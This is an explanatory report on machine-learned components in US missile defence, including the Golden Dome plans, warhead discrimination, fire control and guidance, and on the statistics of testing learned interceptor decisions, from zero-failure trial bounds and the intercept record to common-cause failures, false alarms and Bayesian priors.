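# Machine learning in missile defence: testing, reliability and assurance of learned interceptor decisions

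## What learned models do in missile defence

Missile defence means detecting a missile in flight, working out where it is heading and destroying it before it gets there. It uses satellites, radars, computers, launchers and interceptors, which are the missiles or drones sent up to destroy the threat. Many interceptors carry no explosive warhead and destroy the target by colliding with it, a method called hit-to-kill.

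Computers have done much of this work since the 1980s, following rules that engineers wrote by hand. The newer idea is to give parts of it to machine-learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting a program to data or simulated experience. A learned component is a part of a weapon system built this way. The largest plan to use learned components is Golden Dome, the layered defence of the US homeland that President Trump ordered in January 2025.

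Planners want learned components because attacks are growing larger and faster, and a human operator can follow only a limited number of objects at once. It is hard to tell whether anyone should rely on these components, because live intercept tests are few and expensive, large attacks are rare, and nobody has ever had to stop a nuclear-armed missile. The attacker also chooses the conditions, including how many missiles to launch and which decoys to send with them.

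### One engagement from start to finish

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes, according to APS (2025), a study by the American Physical Society. During the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, the rocket burns and leaves a bright exhaust plume. Infrared sensors on satellites can detect this plume, which gives the first warning.

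The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. For 20 to 30 minutes, the warhead coasts through space along with the spent final stage, pieces of insulation, the hardware that released it and any decoys the attacker included. With no air to slow the lighter objects, a balloon and a warhead follow the same kind of path. The terminal phase begins at an altitude of about 100 km, where the objects meet the atmosphere and the light ones start to fall behind. This phase lasts less than a minute.

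The United States built its Ground-based Midcourse Defense for this case. The system had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California as of 2021, and its parts span 15 time zones, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Fire-control software combines data from seven types of sensor on land, at sea and in space, which officers use to plan the engagement and decide whether to launch. A three-stage booster then carries a "kill vehicle" into the missile's path. Ground stations send the vehicle updated target data during the flight, and in the final stretch it tracks the warhead with its own sensors and steers into it. Afterwards the defenders check whether the warhead was destroyed (damage assessment) and fire again if time allows.

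Stopping the missile while its engine still burns would avoid the decoys, but the defence would have only roughly 100 to 200 seconds to decide whether to fire and get an interceptor to the missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*.

A ground radar detects a hypersonic glide vehicle at shorter range than an ICBM warhead, and the glider's path is harder to predict. A rocket lifts the glider, which then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, turning as it goes. At 40 km altitude, it clears the radar's horizon about 700 km away, and at 3 km a second it covers that distance in about four minutes. An ICBM warhead near the top of its arc, 1,000 km up, is above the horizon from more than 3,000 km away. A computer can predict the warhead's path from a short stretch of tracking, whereas an interception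 point computed for a glider can be wrong a minute later.

A learned model can enter this sequence at three places: discrimination, fire control, and guidance and flight control. Discrimination means distinguishing the warhead from the decoys, debris and other objects around it. Fire control means deciding which threats to engage, with which interceptors and when. Guidance computes the manoeuvre needed to reach the target, and flight control moves the interceptor's fins or thrusters to carry it out.

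### Automation by rule and automation by learning

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne system, have for decades had automatic modes in which the computer can launch without a human command for each shot. These modes follow written rules. An Aegis crew, for example, can specify in advance the speed, height, heading and other features that make an approaching object a target, and the system engages whatever meets them. Such rules can fail badly, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but an engineer can read the rule afterwards, find the condition that was met and change it.

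A learned component's behaviour is determined by thousands or billions of numerical weights rather than written rules, and engineers find out what it does mostly by running it. Public discussion of AI in missile defence tends to merge "automatic" and "learned", but they are separate properties. In the US midcourse programme's first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range brought the interceptor close to the target, and the kill vehicle then guided itself to the collision, according to CSIS. The kill vehicle was fully autonomous in the final seconds, but its software was hand-engineered.

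Engineers build most discrimination models by supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as radar records marked as warhead or decoy. The model gives each example a probability of being a warhead, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A warhead rated at 90% adds a penalty of about 0.1, and one rated at 1% adds about 4.6, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. After enough rounds, the model does well on objects like those in its examples but may do badly on others. Nobody outside the attacking country has a large labelled collection of data on that country's decoys in flight, so developers have to rely on simulations and their own test targets. Specialists use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the conditions in which a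 model is trained or tested and those in which it is used.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can specify the correct action at each moment. The model acts repeatedly in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, which might include points for a hit and a small deduction for each unit of fuel used. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to high total reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. A policy can find tactics that no engineer thought of, but it can also come to depend on a quirk of the simulator, such as a target that always turns the same way, and earn high rewards for a skill that is useless in real flight.

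### Discrimination

The model takes in a stream of measurements on each object: its exact path, its infrared brightness over time, and radar returns that reveal something of its size, shape and spin. It outputs either the probability that each object is the warhead or a ranking of the objects. *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (Guetlein, 2026), his written testimony to the US Senate as director of Golden Dome, lists decoys and other penetration aids among the countermeasures that adversaries are adding to their missiles.

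A model that separates warheads from decoys can miss a warhead or wrongly flag a decoy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attacking missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, and that the model flags 95% of warheads and 10% of decoys. If the defence fires once at every flagged object, it wastes an average of 0.9 interceptors per missile. Against ten missiles, it fires about 18 or 19 interceptors in total. The chance that the model flags all ten warheads is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that the defence never fires at one or more of them. APS uses a salvo of ten North Korean missiles as one of its two test cases, and notes that a single nuclear-armed missile getting through would be catastrophic.

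The defender can lower the probability threshold for firing. Suppose a model gives an object probability p of being the warhead, an interceptor fired at the warhead has probability k of destroying it, L is the loss if the warhead lands, and c is the cost of an interceptor. Firing is worthwhile when p × k × L is greater than c. If k is one half and L is a thousand times c, the defender should fire at any object with more than a 0.2% chance of being the warhead. L is far larger for a nuclear warhead, so the rule favours firing at nearly everything, and an attacker could use cheap balloons to draw interceptors away. The cost of an interceptor must therefore include the value of keeping it for the next missile. The model's probabilities must also be accurate. If a model ranks objects well but reports 0.1% where the true probability is 2%, the defender will hold fire when it should shoot.

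### Fire control

A fire-control model takes in the tracked objects and their likely impact points, the discrimination results, the available interceptors and what each can reach, and the positions of friendly aircraft. It returns either a schedule that pairs interceptors with threats and gives launch times, or a decision to hold.

The software tries to assign interceptors to threats in the way that minimises expected damage, which is the total across all threats of each threat's value times its chance of survival. A threat's value is the harm it does if it lands, and its chance of survival is the product of the chances that each interceptor sent at it fails. Twenty interceptors and ten threats allow 10 to the power of 20 assignments, even ignoring timing. No computer can list them all in the seconds available, so fire-control programs use shortcuts, and a learned policy is another such shortcut.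 *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026), an opinion article by two supporters of Golden Dome, describes how the problem grows with interceptors in orbit. Each has one shot and can reach a boosting missile only while its orbit carries it within range, and a large attack could involve hundreds of launches.

Multiplying interceptors' failure chances gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. In that case, two interceptors that each work 70% of the time stop a threat 91% of the time. If both fly at the same decoy because the model they share misclassified it, the second does not improve the chance of stopping the threat.

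A bad schedule can send three interceptors at one missile and none at another, or use up the stock on the first wave. Engaging the wrong object, such as an airliner or a returning friendly jet, is worse. Fear of that error can also lead defenders to hold fire against a real threat. In January 2024 an attack drone reached Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. Gopalaswamy and Dant note that no interceptor was fired, and three soldiers died. A fire-control model that always refuses to shoot will never endanger a friendly aircraft, so no single error rate can show whether a model is good.

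### Guidance and flight control

In the last seconds, the inputs are measurements from the interceptor's own seeker and motion sensors, and the outputs are an acceleration command and the fin or thruster movements that produce it. The standard hand-written rule, proportional navigation, is a = N × V × ω, where a is the sideways acceleration to command, N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5, V is the speed at which interceptor and target close on each other, and ω is the rate at which the line of sight between them rotates. The rule turns the interceptor until the line of sight stops rotating, which means the two are on a collision course if the distance between them is shrinking.

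Conventional guidance works well against a target that flies predictably. If the target weaves, the interceptor may need more acceleration than it can produce. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might do better in this case by reacting earlier or saving fuel for a late turn. A learned flight controller might also cope with a stuck fin or an engine that produces less thrust than specified.

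A steering error usually wastes one interceptor and leaves the threat in flight. Steering differs from the other roles because nobody can correct a command in the final second, whereas an operator can veto a launch and an officer can query a track that a discrimination model has labelled a decoy. In space the closing speed can reach 10 km a second, or 10 metres a millisecond, and a hit-to-kill vehicle that misses by a metre does not destroy its target.

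### What the United States has announced

At a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 August 2026, General Guetlein gave the fullest public account of Golden Dome's use of AI. He said the system has to combine and interpret all the sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat, close the fire-control loop, carry out the engagement and assess the damage, which "all requires a bunch of artificial intelligence". Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reported that operators would choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated". He expected them to choose more automation as a fight sped up. A month later he added that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop", with a person approving each action.

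Gopalaswamy and Dant accept the need for this adjustable automation but object that Guetlein did not say who would adjust it. Someone must decide that the threat has accelerated, and an adversary may learn what triggers the change. Adjustable automation also affects testing, because each level is in effect a separate system. Evidence is most needed for the fully automated level, which would be used least in peacetime.

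Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argued in August 2025 that command and control against massed or hypersonic attacks must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). That month, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a middle course in which software recommends the intercepts and people supervise "on the loop", able to intervene but no longer performing each step. He thought that could cut the staff who close the fire-control loop from a dozen to two. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reported his remarks and described leaked Pentagon slides that listed an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Officials did not explain what the concept would mean in practice.

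The Army has described its method in more detail. Major General Frank Lozano, its program executive officer for missiles and space, told Defense News in March 2025 that the service wanted AI-enabled fire control, remotely operated launchers and more autonomy, chiefly to reduce the number of soldiers needed, as each launcher now requires a crew of two or three. The Army would first list what each operator does at each terminal of its Integrated Battle Command System, the network that links its radars and launchers. It would then identify the data behind each action, document how they lead to a decision and write algorithms to make the same decision. At set trigger points, the software would have to return the decision to a human. Lozano planned to draw on the new defences of Guam and to shift the Army's yearly test campaign towards autonomy after 2026. His plan seems to involve as much rule-writing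 as machine learning, and he did not say which steps a trained model would take over. In October 2026 an Army official confirmed that the service had earmarked an air defence unit for Golden Dome (Seck, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026).

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The tool would combine video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified reports into a continuously updated account of space and missile threats, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The request states that "existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", which is the discrimination problem. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two, as alerts with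 confidence scores that could go to an analyst, a supervisor or directly into automated command and control. An ICBM warhead travels about 35 km in five seconds, so that delay is far too long for steering an interceptor, though tolerable for identifying a threat.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reported that the same office had asked in February for cheap sensors that could track hypersonic and ballistic missiles and distinguish decoys from real threats. Among contractors, Peck mentions partnerships between Northrop Grumman and the AI firm Camgian, and between BAE and Scale AI.

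### Fielded, under test or planned

Very few learned models are in service in missile defence, as far as the public record shows. The automation in Patriot, Aegis and the midcourse system uses written rules and conventional algorithms. Defense One reported in 2025 that some parts of missile defence, such as target warning, already had AI elements, without detailing what they do.

Golden Dome's first two large trials in 2026 tested its command-and-control software and new links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Officials have not said whether a learned model recommended or chose any shot. AI-enabled fire control, the operators' choice of automation level and the September threat-identification tool are still plans. Officials' public statements include nothing about learned guidance or flight control, which researchers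 have studied in simulation for years.

Guetlein aims to have an initial capability in 2028 and the full architecture by 2035, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The plans depend on money that Congress had not granted in August 2026, when he warned that without it "there's no Golden Dome", as Breaking Defense reported in *If funding falters, ‘there’s no Golden Dome,’ Guetlein warns* (2026).

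Outsiders cannot check much of this because the design is secret. When asked at a public forum in December 2025 for any detail of the architecture, Guetlein replied "I cannot" (transcript of the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland*, 2025). He later said that hackers began to attack the programme's contractors two days after his confirmation in July 2025, and that Pentagon leaders then told his office to go silent. His Senate testimony of April 2026 describes the threats, the budget and the industrial partners, but does not mention artificial intelligence. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* states that US defences "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", but withholds further information on the interceptor programme, citing operational security. The public knows that learned models are to have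 a large part in Golden Dome, but not which decisions they will make, what data trained them or what error rate anyone has agreed to accept.

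## How many tests a rare failure demands

Suppose officials did agree on an acceptable error rate for a learned component. The most direct check would be to run the component many times and count its failures. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the acceptable error rate falls.

### Trials without a failure

Let R be a system's reliability, the probability that it succeeds in any one trial. If the trials are independent, so that one result does not change the odds of the next, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. A system that works 90% of the time passes ten trials in a row about 35% of the time, so ten clean trials are poor evidence that it is any better than that. Testers need a run so long that a system of reliability R would achieve it only 5% of the time. They find its length by solving

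R^n = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln R,

and rounding up. For R = 0.90 the answer is 28.4, so 29 successes in a row let them claim a reliability of at least 0.90 "with 95% confidence". A single failure along the way lengthens the test by more than half.

| Reliability to show at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
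| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by n. This is because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for a small failure probability p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

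Missile defences undergo far fewer live tests than this. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system in 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million each. At that pace, 29 tests would take 36 years and cost $6 billion to $9 billion, and 299 tests would take more than 370 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) estimated that confidence in the system would require tests "on the order of dozens" and judged even that many unaffordable.

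The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that develops and tests these systems, wants to test more often. Its director, Collins (2026), told a House subcommittee in April that the agency would offer test opportunities at least quarterly. At four a year, if each included an intercept, 29 intercept tests would take about seven years and 299 would take about 75 years. He also said the agency was embedding machine learning across the "kill web", the network of sensors, command systems and weapons, so the system under test would be changing during those years.

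Developers can save some trials by testing the parts separately. Suppose an intercept needs discrimination, fire control and guidance all to work, and each passes 59 trials of its own. Multiplying the three lower bounds gives 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857, which is too pessimistic because the three parts are unlikely all to be as bad as their bounds allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3-divided-by-n rule because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. If the parts have reliabilities R₁, R₂ and R₃, the chance that all three pass every trial is (R₁ × R₂ × R₃)^59, so the results support a lower bound of 0.95 for the whole chain. That calculation assumes that the parts fail independently and that each receives the same inputs in its own test as it would in the chain. A guidance policy that has received only accurate tracks may do much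 worse when the track from the discrimination model is doubtful.

### The American intercept record

American hit-to-kill interceptors are commonly credited with 88 hits in 107 attempts since 2001. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* still gives that total, although it lists tests up to 2024. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives a later total of 92 hits in 112 attempts as of August 2021. Both come to 82%. The rate had barely changed since June 2014, when the total was 65 of 81, according to Grego's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (2014). The 2019 edition of the agency's record gives 86 of 105 at the end of 2018. Collins gave no newer total in 2026.

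Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of 74% to 88% for 92 hits in 112 attempts. The older count gives the same interval to the nearest percentage point. Taken at face value, the record would rule out hit rates of 60% and 95%. The individual programmes look quite different.

| Interceptor | Hits and attempts | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
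| All hit-to-kill, since 2001 | 92 of 112 | 82% | 74–88% |
| THAAD (land-based, terminal phase) | 16 of 16 | 100% | 81–100% |
| SM-3 (launched by Aegis) | 36 of 45 | 80% | 66–89% |
| Ground-based midcourse, 1999–2023 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |

The agency credits Aegis with 44 hits in 55 attempts, but ten of those attempts used missiles with explosive warheads, which leaves 36 of 45 for hit-to-kill. For the midcourse system, its sheet gives 12 successes in 19 attempts but lists eight failures, which would make 20 attempts. The midcourse figure in the table comes from the Alliance's list, which includes a hit in December 2023. The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in the same 20 tests, probably because it excludes a 2006 test in which the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow. Grego reports that the Pentagon's head of operational testing scored that test "a hit, but not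 a kill".

Wilson's formula assumes that every attempt had the same chance of success, which was not true of these attempts. The pooled 82% is an average weighted by how often the Pentagon chose to test each weapon, and 36 of the 112 attempts were made by Patriot, which defends against shorter-range missiles. Another dozen THAAD tests would probably raise the average without making Alaska's interceptors any better. Grego adds that even one type of interceptor has no single kill probability, because the odds change with the angle of approach, the time of day, the debris around the target and the countermeasures.

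THAAD's success rate also depends on the starting date chosen. Its perfect record of 16 hits in 16 tests begins in 2006. Seven earlier intercept tests, between 1995 and 1999, produced five misses followed by two hits, and including them would make the record 18 of 23. Leaving them out is reasonable if the later interceptor was different enough, a judgement developers would have to make again with every update to a learned model. Some tests were also near-repeats. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the agency designed the midcourse test of December 2001 to be identical to the one before it, so the two tests covered only one set of conditions.

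For a learned component, the causes of the misses matter more than the total. Most of the causes that the agency lists for the midcourse system and Aegis are mechanical or electrical, such as a cooling fault in a sensor, a kill vehicle that stayed attached to its booster, and a thruster malfunction. Operators caused two of the Aegis failures. The agency attributes none of the misses to an interceptor choosing a decoy over the warhead, but few tests made that error possible. By mid-2016 the midcourse system had hit a warhead in the presence of decoys six times, and in five of those tests the decoys were balloons that looked clearly different from the warhead. Six successes in six tests show with 95% confidence only that reliability is at least 0.61, and only against balloons of that kind.

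### When interceptors share a weakness

Extra interceptors give their full benefit only if their misses are independent. In that case, two interceptors that each hit 90% of the time stop 99% of threats, and four that each hit 60% of the time stop 97%. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) points out that very high kill probabilities for the midcourse system depend on this assumption.

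Now suppose that the same 0.90 average hides a weakness. In 5% of cases, perhaps when the attacker uses one particular type of decoy, the discrimination model always picks the wrong object. To average 0.90 overall, the interceptor must hit in 94.7% of the other cases. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the general formula, which in simplified form is

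K = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − k)^n],

where K is the chance of destroying the target, c is the chance of a failure that affects every shot, k is the chance that one shot succeeds when there is no such failure, and n is the number of shots. With c = 0.05 and k = 0.947, one shot gives 0.90, two give about 0.947 and three give about 0.950. No number of shots exceeds 0.95. Under independence, four interceptors would fail once in 10,000 attempts. With the hidden weakness they fail at least once in 20.

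Testers who fire one interceptor at a time cannot tell these two systems apart, since both hit 90% of the time. To see the difference, they must fire several interceptors under the same conditions or find out why each miss happened. As of early 2025, the midcourse system had fired a salvo at one target only once, in 2019, with two interceptors. Testers may also never encounter the weakness. If they drew conditions at random, they would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of meeting, at least once, a condition that occurs 5% of the time.

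Wilkening's examples of common failures include misclassifying a warhead as a decoy, losing track of the target, and failing to pass tracking data to the interceptors. He wrote long before the current plans for machine learning, but the point applies especially to learned models. Unlike two rocket motors from the same factory, which differ slightly, two copies of a model have identical weights and will usually make the same choice if they receive nearly the same picture.

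Shared failures have already happened in hardware. The second version of the midcourse kill vehicle had a design flaw that let vibration from its own thrusters disturb its guidance unit. Its first test, in January 2010, failed because workers had left out a small locking wire. That failure hid the design flaw, which the next test revealed in December. By then ten interceptors of this design were already in their silos, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Signs of the vibration problem had appeared in tests since 2001, but engineers had at first blamed electromagnetic interference. Repairing the interceptors and demonstrating that the new version worked cost at least $1.98 billion. If a commander had fired four of the flawed interceptors at one warhead, all four would have had the same fault.

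Gunnery analysts have long separated the two kinds of error. In Washburn's *Notes on Firing Theory* (2002), "dispersion" is the random scatter of individual shots, and "bias" is an error common to all of them, such as a wrong estimate of where the target is. The shots then land close together in the wrong place. Washburn's remedy is to spread out the aim points instead of aiming every shot at the same point. The nearest equivalent in discrimination would be to send the second interceptor at a different object, or to let a different model choose its target. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and two models trained on the same simulated decoys may make the same ones.

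Nuclear weapons engineers faced the same problem with ageing warheads. Darby, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the accepted limits on weapon reliability assumed that weapons fail independently. Darby extended the limits to cover common-cause failure, in which one kind of degradation disables many weapons together.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Testers must measure a model's false alarms as well as its reliability against real threats. A missile defence system also monitors aircraft, satellites, debris and other countries' rocket launches, nearly all of them harmless. Even a model that raises only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless tracks (a track is the record of one moving object) will raise ten on average in a million. If nobody attacks while those tracks are collected, every alarm will be false.

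If the million tracks do include one real missile and the model catches it, there are about eleven alarms and only one is real. An operator who sees an alarm should then put the chance of an attack at about 9%. The general formula is

P(attack | alarm) = d × b ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)],

where b is the share of tracks that are real threats (the base rate), d is the share of threats that the model detects, and f is the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, an alarm is more likely true than false only if f is smaller than about d × b, which here means fewer than one false alarm in a million tracks.

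The same model's alarms are far more likely to be real in wartime. If one track in a hundred is hostile and the model detects them all, 99.9% of its alarms are real. Only the base rate has changed, not the model's weights or error rate. Operators, and any software that acts on alarms by itself, therefore need an estimate of how likely an attack was beforehand to interpret an alarm correctly.

False-alarm rates are easier to measure than hit rates, because harmless tracks are plentiful and developers can replay recordings. By the 3-divided-by-n rule, showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless tracks without an alarm, and showing one below one in a million takes about 3 million. Busy radars can collect that many. But the recordings will repeat the same airline routes and satellites, so 3 million tracks may include far fewer independent cases. The tracks most likely to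 cause a false alarm are unusual ones, such as those of a failed space launch or a damaged aircraft, which are also the rarest in the recordings.

### When the opponent chooses the conditions

All of these bounds treat each trial as a random draw from the conditions the system will meet in use. That can be roughly true for a medical device or a car if the testers take care, but an attacker does not choose the conditions of an attack at random.

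If a discrimination model passes 299 trials in a row, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it is at least 99% reliable. A failure rate of 1% could be spread evenly over all attacks, or it could come entirely from one unusual arrangement of decoys that makes up 1% of the test conditions and defeats the model every time. A model with that defect would still pass all 299 trials about 5% of the time, which is the risk the calculation allows. Under random conditions, both models fail once in a hundred attacks, but if an attacker finds the bad arrangement and uses it on every missile, the defective model always fails. The test result limits only the average failure rate, which can be much higher under particular conditions, and it does not cover decoys that the testers never thought to include.

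Simulation allows many more trials. The Missile Defense Agency's *Test and Targets* describes models and simulations as the source of "a statistical determination of effectiveness", with ground and flight tests to check that the simulations are accurate. A million simulated engagements without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a million, but only for attacks like those the programmers wrote. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that simulations cannot reveal unknown kinds of failure. Its example is a 2010 test in which unburned fuel from the target's booster confused the radar that was supposed to pick out the warhead.

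In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's modified Scud missiles were so badly built that they broke up and swerved on the way down, and the fragments and swerves acted as unintended countermeasures. Wilkening estimates that each Patriot shot had a 0.09 to 0.25 chance of a kill, possibly lower, which is far below earlier estimates. In 1999 the designers of newer interceptors expected a chance of 0.80 to 0.85 per shot. Wilkening thought that plausible against a single warhead without countermeasures, but nobody could say how far it might drop under other conditions.

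The attacker has a testing problem too. The American Physical Society notes that decoys made to look like warheads might need flight tests before their owner could trust them, and the other side can observe a flight test. A balloon that hides the warhead inside might need only ground tests, out of sight. Wilkening also thought that continual testing against countermeasures devised by American specialists could make US defences robust against countries such as North Korea, but probably not against Russia or China. His argument depends on how inventive those specialists are, which cannot be measured by counting successful trials.

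### What prior knowledge can save

The table of required trials leaves out what engineers know about a new interceptor before the first test. They usually know a good deal from physics, tests of the parts and earlier versions. Bayesian statistics lets them use this knowledge by stating their belief about the system's reliability before testing (the prior) and updating it with each test result. The answer is also easier to use because it is the probability that the system is adequate, whereas 95% confidence means only that an inadequate system would pass no more than 5% of the time.

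Switching methods saves almost nothing by itself. If the engineers begin with a flat prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, they need 298 clean trials to be 95% sure of a reliability of at least 0.99, instead of 299. The saving comes from a strong prior. Suppose that engineers are 90% sure that a model is sound, meaning that it practically never fails, and think there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw and works only 95% of the time. After n clean trials, the probability that it is sound is

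0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95^n),

which passes 95% after 15 trials. If they had started at 50%, they would have needed 58.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends using informative priors for events that have not yet happened. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation. In missile defence, an exaggerated failure rate could lead a commander to fire four interceptors where two would be enough and run out before the second wave. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that relatively high prior confidence in a self-driving car could reduce the failure-free driving needed to a feasible distance.

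That result uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only a few limited beliefs and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to trials that may not be independent, with examples from nuclear plant safety and self-driving cars. They found that unless an assessor has a certain amount of confidence before testing starts, good results eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough. In some cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few.

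A reliable system would produce a long run of successes, but so would an unreliable one if the trials were all close copies of an easy case. As successes accumulate, a sceptical assessor may therefore begin to suspect that the tests are too alike. Missile tests raise this concern when they use similar targets, the same ranges and the same time of day. A few scattered failures are some evidence that the trials do vary. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) concludes that assuming independence can make Bayesian assessments "extremely optimistic".

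The reliability estimate then depends on where the prior comes from. For a booster or a battery, engineers can base it on hundreds of ground firings and a well-understood design. For a discrimination model, they have mostly its scores on simulated objects and American test targets. If the simulated decoys are wrong, the prior and the simulated trials that seem to confirm it will share the same error, and more runs will make engineers more confident without correcting it. The prior must also include assumptions about what the opponent will do, which have to come from intelligence about foreign missiles and can't be corrected by any test against an American target.

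## How missile defences are tested now

The Missile Defense Agency flies a few missiles each year, too few to measure a small failure rate directly. It uses the results to check its simulations, which it can run thousands of times. Trust in the system therefore depends on how closely the simulations match real missiles. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reports on this every year to the defense secretary and Congress. *Missile Defense System (MDS)* contains its findings for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

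DOT&E found that the midcourse system for homeland defence, when supported by its full set of sensors, has shown it can stop only "a small number" of long-range missiles that carry "simple countermeasures". The assessment does not mention machine learning, so what its findings mean for learned components is an inference from how developers train and judge such models.

### From simulation to intercept

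The agency works up from single parts to the whole system, and from software to real missiles.

| Kind of test | What is real | What is simulated | Example from fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital simulation | At most, some of the weapon's own software | Threat, sensors, interceptor and collision | Scored runs of Aegis terminal defence, September 2025 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop ground test | Computers and some sensors | Threat and interceptor flight | Homeland defence with new radar functions, August 2025 |
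| Tracking exercise | Target, sensors and communications | Interceptor | Alaska radar test, June 2025 |
| Intercept flight | Target, sensors and interceptor | Nothing, though the target is a stand-in for an enemy missile | Aegis intercept from Guam, December 2024 |

A hardware-in-the-loop test has to run in real time because the real computers expect signals at that speed, so a half-hour attack takes half an hour to test. A purely digital simulation has no such limit, so it is the only stage that can supply very large numbers of trials.

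In the June 2025 tracking exercise, an aircraft launched a target over the northern Pacific, and two radars, including the new Long Range Discrimination Radar, tracked it as it flew more than 2,000 km off the southern coast of Alaska. The midcourse system used the radars' data to simulate an engagement, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*, a military press release. This was the first live test in which the new radar tracked an ICBM-like target. The Missile Defense Agency had planned the exercise for fiscal 2022 and then for 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency’s long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025).

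DOT&E lists 22 test events for the year. Crews fired live interceptors in three of them: the Guam test, a NATO exercise at sea, and an Army test of Patriot against a manoeuvring aerial target that carried jamming equipment. None of the three involved the midcourse system that defends the US homeland or needed a test plan approved by DOT&E. The office's staff observed only the Guam test.

The same year's tests included Advanced Object Classification, an upgraded discrimination function that helps the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska, classify the objects it tracks. The Space Force put the upgraded radar through a simulated operational test in April and May 2025, and the radar then used the function on the live target in June. Collins, the agency's director, called the result "a huge success" and said the agency was awarding a contract to install the function at all the radars of this type.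 He did not say whether it contains a learned model. If it does, the public evidence of how it performs in live tests comes from one American target.

### How a flight checks a simulation

Before a flight test, engineers simulate it and write down what they expect, such as how the target's radar brightness will flicker as it tumbles, or when the interceptor's seeker will find it. Afterwards they rerun the simulation with the actual launch time and trajectory and compare the results with data recorded during the flight. This comparison is called validation. Verification is a separate check that the program does what its designers intended. The last step is accreditation, an official finding that the simulation is credible enough for a stated use. A simulation accredited for one warhead in sunlight might not be accredited for ten warheads at night.

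A flight test checks the simulation under one set of conditions, and engineers rely on physics to extend the simulation to other conditions. That works well for gravity and air resistance, but less well for a tumbling decoy or a cloud of fragments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016) argues that models are not suited to simulating conditions that no live test has covered. Its examples are targets in darkness, several interceptors fired at one target, and a wide range of closing speeds and angles.

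Learned components probably need to be tested at more closely spaced conditions than conventional software. An engineer can often work out from a tracking program's equations how it will behave between two tested conditions, but a learned classifier's output may change abruptly between them in a way an engineer could not predict from its weights.

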